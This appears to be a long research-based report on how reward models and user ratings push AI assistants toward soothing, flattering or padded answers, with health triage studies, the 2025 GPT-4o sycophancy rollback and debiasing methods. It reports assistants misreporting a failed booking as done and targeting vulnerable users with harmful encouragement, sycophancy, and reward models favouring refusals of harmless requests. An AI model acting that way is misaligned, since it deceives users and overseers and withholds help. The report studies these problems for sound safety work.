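| Alarming | "This could be a fatal asthma attack. People die because they wait too long. Go to the emergency department now." |
| Soothing | "That sounds exhausting, but try not to panic. It looks like a moderate flare-up, and you don't seem to be in immediate danger. Rest, and see your doctor in the next day or two." |
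| Gentle and specific | "Please call an ambulance or get someone to take you to the emergency department now. When a rescue inhaler has stopped helping, you need stronger treatment than you have at home, even if you can still talk. I know that's frightening to read. Sit upright and keep your inhaler with you while you wait." |

In this example, the alarming answer is far better than the soothing one. The gentle and specific answer puts the instruction before the sympathy, in case the reader stops after one sentence. It gives no percentage because the advice would be the same whether the chance of respiratory failure was 5% or 50%.

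A rater who doesn't know that an inhaler that stops helping is a danger sign may see two plausible answers and pick the kinder one. The standard Bradley-Terry loss gives that choice the same weight as a choice between two answers about a sore throat, although a mistake about the inhaler is much more harmful.

One product gave advice close to the soothing sample. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 variants, which changed details such as the patient's race and sex or whether relatives had played down the symptoms. The tool had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

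In the asthma case, the tool chose 24 to 48 hours in 28 of 32 responses. In one explanation, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, then discounted it because he was "still speaking in full sentences". Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the tool often recognised dangerous findings "yet still reassured the patient".

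### How often chatbots miss emergencies

According to the study's headline figure, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies. This is based on 64 responses to only four cases, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the tool missed no emergencies in 128 responses. It seems to have had trouble with emergencies that depend on how the illness is progressing, rather than with emergencies in general.

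Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six other models, without varying the patient's details. They did not have access to ChatGPT Health. The original prompt required a letter from A to D and banned clarifying questions. With that prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergencies in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When they asked for a letter in reply to the same rewritten messages, it fell to 21%.

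An earlier test with their own version of the asthma case showed the opposite effect. Three of five models chose emergency care in at most 6 of 25 attempts when they had to answer with a letter, but in all 25 when they could write freely.

So 52% isn't a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. Some of the free-text failures were also less serious than the word "failure" implies, since every one advised care the same day. Many answers told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign appeared, which a single-message test can't follow up. Even so, the asthma case looks like a weak spot. With the original prompt, all of the other models' failures came from the version that listed only symptoms, where 8 of 12 responses failed.

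Newer models also differ from one another. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three on questions about breathing problems. For high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 advised less urgent care than needed in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11.

### What people without medical training prefer

Ratings could still teach an assistant to handle such cases if raters noticed when an answer was medically wrong. In MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people without medical expertise evaluated answers to health questions. Doctors on an online health platform wrote some of the answers, and a language model wrote the rest. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy.

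The participants couldn't reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers as the most valid, trustworthy and complete, so their ratings partly reflected accuracy. But they rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and said they were likely to follow the advice in them, some of which was potentially harmful.

Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, studied a case where accurate advice is unwelcome. At a large campus in Bangalore, they showed 100 people pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. The two chatbots asked similar questions and made the same diagnosis. One then followed medical guidelines, while the other recommended what many local doctors prescribe, such as antibiotics for the cold.

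54% of participants chose the overprescribing chatbot in at least two of the three cases. The abstract describes this as a majority rejecting the accurate advice, but the difference from an even split was not statistically significant. The split by education was clearer. Among participants with a degree, 64% preferred the accurate chatbot, compared with 28% of those whose education ended at or before grade 12. If a developer recruited raters from only one of these groups, the choice of group could determine which treatment the reward model favoured.

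Participants often wanted action, and several dismissed advice to rest because they could have worked that out themselves. Some also called the overprescribing chatbot "more empathetic" or "more understanding", although it wasn't soothing and the conversations differed little except in the treatment. If raters judge warmth partly by whether they like the advice, a separate score for warmth won't isolate tone.

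Raghunath and colleagues then showed another 100 people the overprescribing chatbot alongside a version of the accurate one that briefly explained its advice, for example by saying that antibiotics treat bacterial infections, not colds. 85% preferred the accurate chatbot. The two groups took part in different phases and weren't randomly assigned, but the change in preference is large. Raters may respond better to unwelcome advice when it is explained than when it is softened.

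Hiring experts as raters helps only if they understand the statistics. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer describe an experiment in which 48 experienced physicians estimated the chance that a patient with a positive stool test had colorectal cancer. Half of them received the information as percentages, and their answers ranged from 1% to 99%. The other half were told that of 10,000 people, 30 have the cancer, 15 of those 30 test positive, and 300 people without the cancer also test positive. The chance is therefore 15 in 315, or about 5%, and most of this group got it right. Developers could give raters the figures as counts before asking which answer is better.

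### Empathy and accuracy in medical answers

Chatbots often sound kinder than doctors. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten studies in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. AI replies scored significantly higher for empathy than physicians' replies in five of six direct comparisons. In the four studies they could combine, AI replies scored 1.02 standard deviations higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen physician's reply about 76% of the time.

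In one large study, evaluators judged 45.1% of chatbot replies empathetic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' replies. Part of the gap may reflect length or effort, since busy doctors write short messages and the AI replies in the review tended to be longer and contain more information. None of the studies in the review was a randomised trial.

Empathy scores are also a poor guide to whether an answer is safe. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots with 53 questions about prognosis. Five health professionals rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

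| Chatbot | Safe answers | Median accuracy (1–5) | Median empathy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 91% | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| ChatGPT | 79% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Copilot | 77% | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Doubao | 70% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek | 62% | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Four of the chatbots had the same median empathy score, although their median accuracy ranged from 3.0 to 4.8. Gemini led on all three measures, so a chatbot can be more empathetic without being less accurate. The only statistically significant pairwise difference in safety was between Gemini and DeepSeek.

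An answer could count as unsafe for opposite reasons, including causing excessive fear or hopelessness and playing down the need for professional care. The safety percentages combine these mistakes, so they can't show which was more common.

The lung cancer questions also show when it is right to leave out a precise number. Survival depends on the cancer's stage and mutations, the treatment and many other factors, and patients often mention none of these. Jiang and colleagues therefore expected a good answer to explain what affects survival and avoid a firm personal prediction. An assistant that told a patient "you have eight months" would be blunt and specific, but it would be claiming knowledge it didn't have.

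### The complaint that answers are too cautious

Some critics think chatbots frighten people too much. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that overly cautious health answers can harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Advice to keep checking for unlikely symptoms, or to see a doctor "just in case", can reinforce the behaviour that keeps the disorder going. They treat direct reassurance as neutral rather than good, because it may bring temporary relief but hinder recovery.

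Their evidence is thin. They asked three chatbots 21 questions based on the concerns of two authors with experience of OCD, and one of the authors labelled the answers. A second rater labelled a sample of ten, with moderate agreement (an average kappa of 0.53). The paper makes a plausible case that the harm exists but can't show how common it is.

Other research does find needless alarm. In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked Google's AI Overviews and the search engine Perplexity about the complications of 28 medical procedures. Only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's gave any statistics on how rare the complications were, and only 6% and 10% mentioned the procedure's benefits. Without those statistics, a patient can't tell common complications from rare ones, even if everything listed is true.

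The wording of the question could also bias the answer. When Wong and colleagues asked Google why a procedure was dangerous and then why it was safe, the two answers shared on average only 16% of their combined sources.

ChatGPT Health missed emergencies, but it also recommended too much care in 65% of the cases that people could have managed at home. The extra care was usually a scheduled visit to a doctor, and never a trip to the emergency department.

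Catching emergencies means sending some people to hospital unnecessarily. Suppose a missed emergency is 100 times as harmful as a needless trip. Sending someone is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 101, so most of the people sent could turn out to be fine. If the trip does ten times as much harm, for example by feeding severe health anxiety, the threshold rises to 1 in 11. These ratios are invented, but they show why the same cautious answer can suit one person and harm another. The soothing answer about asthma is still unjustified, because the chance of an emergency there is far above either threshold.

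### Whether ratings are to blame

None of these studies traces a softened health answer to a reward model. They measure either what people prefer or how finished chatbots behave, and a chatbot's behaviour also depends on its other training, its instructions and how the test is set up.

The researchers suggest several causes. Ramaswamy and colleagues think that ChatGPT Health's drift towards the middle options may come from a shortage of extreme cases in its training data. Guo and colleagues point to developers' values and concerns about liability. In Duke Today's *The Hidden Risks of Asking AI for Health Advice*, the researcher Monica Agrawal comes closest to blaming preferences, saying that "people like models that agree with them". One chatbot in her team's data warned that only professionals should perform a procedure, then explained how to do it at home. But she was interpreting such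 conversations, not testing how the models were trained.

The *Nature* study on warmth found that warm models made more errors on medical questions, but those models were trained to be warm through supervised fine-tuning, not human ratings.

A developer could test the link directly by writing pairs of equally warm answers to emergency questions, one advising immediate care and the other advising a wait, and checking which the reward model scored higher. The developer would then ask the assistant the same questions before and after RLHF. If the reward model favoured waiting and the assistant shifted toward that advice after RLHF, ratings would be a likely cause. If the shift had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, the developer would have to look for another cause.

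### Rubrics written by physicians

Developers can also score health answers with physician-written rubrics. OpenAI's HealthBench does this for thousands of medical conversations, and each criterion adds or subtracts points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains.

An invented rubric for the asthma question shows how this differs from a preference:

| Criterion | Points | Alarming | Soothing | Gentle and specific |
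|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to get emergency care now | +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Explains that the inhaler's failure is the warning sign | +5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Says how to get there or what to do meanwhile | +3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Acknowledges how the person feels | +2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Suggests that it is safe to wait a day or more | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Total (out of 20) | | 10 | −8 | 20 |

The soothing answer gets two points for sympathy but still scores 18 points lower than the alarming one. In the earlier reward model calculation, gentleness counted for about twice as much as accuracy because few raters noticed the error. Here a physician decides how much each counts, and a grader checks for the missing instruction even if a lay reader wouldn't notice the omission.

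A rubric is only as good as the judgement used to write it. If every rubric gave points for advising a doctor's visit, training on them would produce the excessive caution that Guo and colleagues describe. Longer answers also have more chances to meet criteria, so a rubric that doesn't penalise padding could encourage longer answers.

Physicians don't always agree on the right answer, either. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to review 15 disputed responses from their triage test, and the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6. OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, which includes emergency triage, yet its advice to most of the asthma patients was still to wait.

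A rubric also can't establish whether a frightened person has understood the answer, so developers have to test readers. In one of the studies that Richter and colleagues reviewed, patients scored 7.98 out of 10 for comprehension with pathology reports that GPT-4 had simplified, compared with 5.23 for the originals. Developers could test the pill answers in a similar way, by asking readers what they would do next and how many women in 10,000 get a clot.

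## User feedback and release testing: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Users of a public assistant rate it for free when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two answers shown side by side, or keep using the assistant. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to ChatGPT's training rewards. It began withdrawing the update within days because the assistant had become too flattering.

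### How users' ratings differ from paid ones

Paid raters follow written guidelines and usually compare two or more responses to a prompt the developer chose. Users rate answers to their own questions, without guidelines and often with no other answer to compare. They know what they meant by the question, but they may favour answers that agree with them.

Few users rate responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. The feedback therefore depends heavily on which users choose to click. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the inherited disease and get Response A, with the one-in-five figure, while another 1,000 get the soothing Response B. If 600 of A's readers are satisfied and 2% of those press thumbs-up, A gets 12 clicks. If only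 500 of B's readers are satisfied but relief makes 6% of them click, B gets 30. Anyone who later learns the figure from a doctor will already have closed the chat, so the feedback won't reflect what they learned.

A click also reflects the conversation around the response. When raters compare two responses to the same prompt, the topic and the person's mood are the same for both, so they don't affect the comparison. They can affect whether someone leaves a heart. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often left one as a goodbye. A reward model trained on hearts can therefore learn to score farewells highly, even though the conversation had gone well before anyone said goodbye.

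Other researchers have tried signals that don't need a click. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowdworkers reading chatbot answers and tracked their gaze through webcams. A reward model that used these signals reached 64% accuracy, compared with 55% for one that used only the text. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied what users write next, such as a request for clarification. Training on the content of these replies helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Researchers outside AI companies have little data for such work because, as *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) points out, there are few open datasets of real conversations.

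### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million responses to predict which ones users would give a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts.

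The researchers compared the versions in an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The version that received the most hearts from users also had the largest drop in its helpfulness score. That score comes from a reward model trained on paid raters' comparisons, so part of the drop may only reflect a difference between what users and paid raters want. But some of the new behaviour was plainly worse. The most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the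 original.

The farewells explain little of the gain in hearts. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so raising their share by two percentage points should add only about 2% to the heart rate. Tone probably explains more, since the answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, their length barely changed, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

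Han and colleagues write that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness. The milder version is better evidence for the method, but its gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

The A/B test couldn't reveal the problem because it measured the same clicks that the reward model was trained to predict. The version that kept saying goodbye scored highest of the three on that measure.

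### When only a few users reward bad advice

Average feedback can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some users wanted approval for drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage them. When others asked it to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about one.

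In one experiment, only 2% of the users seeking therapy-like advice rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and give them that encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The vulnerable users were probably easier to recognise than they would be in real life, because the researchers gave each one a background that implied the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

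Even so, the experiment shows how a release test could miss such behaviour. If the targeted users make up 2% of all users, a tester who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of theirs. The average rating would go up, because the targeted users are pleased. Williams and colleagues also found that the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

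### The update to GPT-4o

OpenAI published two reports on the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days of the release, and a longer account followed on 2 May 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. The company often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into an update.

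The April update changed how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

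OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part in tipping the scales". Neither report gives the weight on the thumbs reward or the result of training without it. The thumbs data is therefore a plausible contributor, but nobody outside the company can tell how much it contributed.

Three kinds of check could have caught the problem before launch:

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the launch |
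|---|---|---|
| Offline tests, including chat and personality | Generally good | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage can all reward flattery |

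OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good numbers and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

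ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that the whole industry had the problem and that there was no easy fix.

### What to check before a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, take hands-on testing more seriously and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It did not say who would have the power to block a launch. The case suggests a more specific procedure:

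1. Write a test for every behaviour that the company's own rules forbid. The Model Spec already told the model not to be sycophantic, as Fortune noted during the rollback, but no release test measured whether it obeyed. A developer could give the old and new models the same prompts containing a mistaken claim, such as "I take after my father, so my risk is only about one in twenty." With about 700 prompts per model, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful agreement from 10% to 15%.
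2. Test the combined model, even if every change has passed alone. If the result is worse than expected, retrain without each major change in turn to find out which ones matter.
3. Judge the A/B test partly on something that the training doesn't reward. Independent raters could read a sample of the conversations, with extra ones from users who seem distressed or dependent. The developer could also ask users a week later whether the advice held up.
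4. Let expert testers put a launch on hold, and ask them to describe the kind of prompt that worries them. The team can then build a test for it.

The hold matters most when users like a model that the testers doubt. If the new test shows that the model endorses more false claims, the users' approval is weak evidence that the model is better, because they may be approving of the flattery. If the test shows only a change of manner, the users may be right and the testers may simply prefer the old style. A hold like this would have delayed the GPT-4o update by days or weeks, which seems a minor drawback given that the update lasted four days.

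### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

OpenAI soon heard the opposite complaint from users, who found GPT-5, released in August 2025, colder than its predecessor. According to Can (2026), in the Turkish news report *ChatGPT artık kullanıcılara iltifat etmeye başlayacak* ("ChatGPT will now start complimenting users"), the company responded by making the model friendlier, with small compliments. A developer who adds compliments needs to check that the assistant doesn't start praising bad plans.

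Letting users choose the assistant's personality avoids some of this conflict. OpenAI promised this option after the GPT-4o rollback, reasoning that a single default can't suit everyone, and GPT-5 came with several presets. Presets make sense for cheerfulness, since people disagree about how much of it they want, but less sense for agreement, because someone who picks the warmest preset still needs to be told when a risk is one in five.

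### What companies now measure

In October 2025 OpenAI began publishing tests of responses to people in mental distress and of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The update led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards.

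In December 2025, OpenAI reported mixed results for GPT-5.2 on difficult conversations about emotional reliance. The reasoning version scored 0.955 out of 1, up from 0.785 for GPT-5.1, while the faster "instant" version fell from 0.945 to 0.938. These scores don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. According to the GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI's offline tests are close to a worst case and typically use very long conversations that already contain bad responses from older models. Measurements of live traffic estimate how common a problem is and can detect changes in how people use the model.

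By September 2026 the rules on dependence were more explicit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model should not encourage relationships that are exclusive or create dependency, whatever the user's age. It scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among under-18s and was less likely to add excessive or judgemental caveats.

However, OpenAI did not give sycophancy its own heading in the card's sections on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment. Related results may appear under other headings, but a test of emotional reliance can't replace a test of sycophancy, because a model could discourage dependence and still agree with a user that the risk is one in twenty.

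User feedback also has a role in testing. OpenAI's October 2026 system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, has a section on hallucinations in cases that users flagged. This use of feedback is safer than rewarding clicks if someone else decides what the right answer was, because the user's complaint then only helps to choose the question.

OpenAI still presents sycophancy as a problem to work on. *Egy korszak véget ér* (PCWPlus, October 2026), a Hungarian news report, says the company increasingly emphasizes having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users think the flattery is as bad as ever. The reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise, but they are too few to settle the matter.

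Anthropic has estimated how often sycophancy occurs in real conversations. In a passage that Willison quoted in May 2026, the company reported that an automatic classifier had found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

The relationship figure is more worrying than the spirituality figure, because Claude gets only one side of a conflict and the *Science* experiments showed that endorsement can make people less willing to repair a relationship. The spirituality figure is harder to interpret, because the classifier measured willingness to push back, and it isn't obvious how often an assistant should push back on someone's faith.

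Anthropic's percentages also can't be compared with OpenAI's scores, which come from deliberately difficult cases and measure something else. Comparing companies requires giving every model the same prompts, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did in their test of inappropriate agreement.

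## Correcting tone and format, and checking that it worked

A developer who finds that an assistant pads, soothes or flatters too much can change the ratings, correct the reward model, or base the reward on something other than raters' preferences. Any of these can reduce one bias while increasing another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule this out.

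### Changing the ratings

Clearer instructions are the easiest correction, but they can create a new bias. OpenAI asked raters to favor openness about uncertainty, which seems to have led InstructGPT to hedge on simple questions. Telling raters to mark down needless hedges as well as missing ones might have prevented this.

If raters mark accuracy and tone separately, the developer can decide how much each counts. In the earlier reward model example, gentleness had a weight of 0.85 and accuracy 0.41, so a gentle wrong answer outscored a blunt right one. With separate scores, the developer could reverse that order by multiplying the accuracy score by anything above 2.1. Separate marks don't help raters find errors, though, so people who check the facts should give the accuracy marks.

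Developers can also add pairs matched on style. For the health question, they could proceed as follows:

1. Take a gentle, accurate answer and change "one in five" to "one in eight", leaving everything else alone. Do the same with a blunt answer.
2. Label the accurate version as preferred in both pairs.
3. Rewrite the gentle, accurate answer bluntly, check that the facts are unchanged, and ask raters to compare the two. This measures how much they value tone by itself.
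4. Mix these pairs with the ordinary ratings and retrain the reward model.

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five reward models on a similar mixture, in which rewrites changed one attribute, such as length. Average accuracy rose by 2.0 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer is more polished. On Arena votes where style conflicted with human preference, it rose from 32.8% to 37.0%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

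Deleting biased pairs is simpler, but it can remove useful information. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, added a format bias to a public dataset, following Zhang and colleagues' design. In 0.7% of the training pairs, a response with bold text was preferred to an otherwise identical plain one, and in 1.4%, a response with a list was. The table compares standard training with two corrections.

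| | Standard training | Biased pairs removed | Information-theoretic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the bold version | 89.0% | 49.0% | 51.2% |
| Chooses the list version | 92.5% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Change in accuracy on RewardBench's four groups (points) | – | −7.6 to −3.7 | −5.3 to +8.7 |

Removing the biased pairs fixed the format bias but lowered accuracy in every group. The planted pairs were only about 2% of the data and contained no information about content, so removing them alone should have had little effect on accuracy. The filter may also have removed ordinary pairs in which the better response happened to use bold text or a list.

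Giving some pairs less weight can backfire too. *Patterning in Practice* reweighted training pairs to improve a reward model's RM-Bench results, but accuracy on one group of safety questions fell by 44 points. Lamparth and colleagues explain that the new weights reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the reward model shifted towards favouring refusals of harmless requests.

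### Correcting the reward model

The simplest correction to a reward model is to subtract a fixed amount for every character or token. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared a penalty of 0.001 per character with two other methods. One, locally weighted regression, estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts it. The other is their own method, which changes the activity of certain neurons. These are the RM-Bench results for FsfairX, one of the reward models that strongly favoured bold text in Zhang and colleagues' tests:

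| Correction | Right answer more polished | Wrong answer more polished | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Locally weighted regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron intervention | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The length penalty reduced the bias but put polished correct answers at some disadvantage. Locally weighted regression reversed the bias, so polish counted against a response. Like Arena's style control, neither method can separate information from padding.

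The neuron intervention has three steps:

1. Measure five features in 500 benchmark examples: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt's wording, exclamation marks and bold text.
2. Find the neurons whose activity rises or falls most closely with each feature.
3. When scoring a new response, set those neurons to their median values.

The intervention estimates how two responses would compare if they had the same length and layout, and it changes fewer than 2% of the neurons. It barely changed FsfairX's accuracy on the hard pairs, but it raised a smaller reward model's accuracy on them from 45.7% to 47.6%. When Shinoda and colleagues used that smaller model to rank training pairs for a Llama assistant, the assistant's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 50.1%, compared with 47.5% without the intervention, though its answers were no shorter. A Gemma assistant trained the same way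 did slightly worse with the intervention. The method seems to avoid the usual trade-off partly because it changes little.

#### Removing a direction

The method Fein and colleagues used for hedging, which removes one direction from the reward model's activations, also works for length. They found the length direction by comparing long and short correct answers to the same school mathematics problems. Developers of some newer reward models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, but tests showed that these models had overcorrected and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Removing the direction reduced this bias, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

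The right strength of correction varies between models. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers, then measured the correlation between the label a reward model favoured and whether it could pick the right answer. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. In the second model, removing them at half strength did no harm.

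The method failed on sycophancy. The reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer correctly, and removing the agreement direction could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty on agreement, but a developer would still have to avoid penalising justified agreement.

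#### Training the reward model to ignore an attribute

Li and colleagues build the correction into training. Their method uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also captures relationships that don't follow a straight line. For length, each round of training works like this:

1. Label each pair by whether the preferred response is longer or shorter.
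2. Train a small classifier to guess that label from the reward model's internal representation of the two responses.
3. Update the reward model to predict raters' choices while making its representation less useful to the classifier.

The correlation between score and length on RM-Bench fell only from 0.53 to 0.47. An assistant trained with the corrected reward model averaged 679 tokens per answer, compared with 754 for the baseline. Its average accuracy across nine benchmarks was 66.2%, compared with 62.8% for the baseline and 61.4% with a fixed length penalty. About three quarters of the gain over the baseline came from one benchmark, TriviaQA, so the gain is weak evidence of better general ability.

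#### Choosing corrections for each dataset

The methods so far require the developer to decide in advance which bias to remove. Liu and colleagues' BiasReducer first learns a separate correction for each of several attributes, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. Given a new set of responses, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward model's scores vary with them and by how much each correction would change the scores. It then applies the highest-ranked corrections to the model's final weights, without new ratings.

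Across five reward models, the correction raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs and by 18.0 points on the Arena votes where style and preference conflict. The researchers then trained two small assistants using a corrected reward model. Using it instead of the original shortened one assistant's answers from 331 to 285 words and the other's from 318 to 291. An AI judge found less sycophancy in both and rated quality slightly higher in one and unchanged in the other. The main results don't include factual accuracy or confidence, either of which could have worsened.

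### Replacing raters' preferences

A rubric replaces raters' overall verdicts. With a physician-written rubric like those in HealthBench, an AI judge checks a response against each item, and reinforcement learning uses the total points as the reward. The rubric can award points for sympathy only if the answer gives the correct risk. But its wording can introduce its own bias, as the supportiveness rubric did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment.

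Written principles are less specific. The AI judge reads a principle such as "be honest about risk without causing needless fear", compares two responses, and picks the one that follows it better. Developers can use these choices instead of human ratings. This is cheap and makes the standard public, but the judge has to interpret "needless" in each case.

AI judges also have format biases, such as GPT-4 Turbo's strong bias toward bold text, so replacing human raters with one could make the assistant's format worse. If the same judge supplies the reward and grades the finished assistant, the test won't reveal the judge's biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend grading with a judge that doesn't share the reward's specification.

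An independent AI judge can help find a reward model's biases. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit of a Skywork reward model in which responses were rewritten without changing their length, and the reward model's scores were then compared with a leading language model's judgement. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 suspect attributes that the judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. An audit like this can't detect a bias that the judge and the reward model share.

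### A length penalty that made the assistant overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues tested what a length penalty does to other behaviour. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, for 600 steps of GRPO with the Skywork reward model from that audit. The reward was

reward model score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They used three values of λ and ran each four times. At λ = 8, a ten-token hedge costs 0.8 points.

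| | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance of more confidence in a right answer than a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 58% | 65% | 60% |

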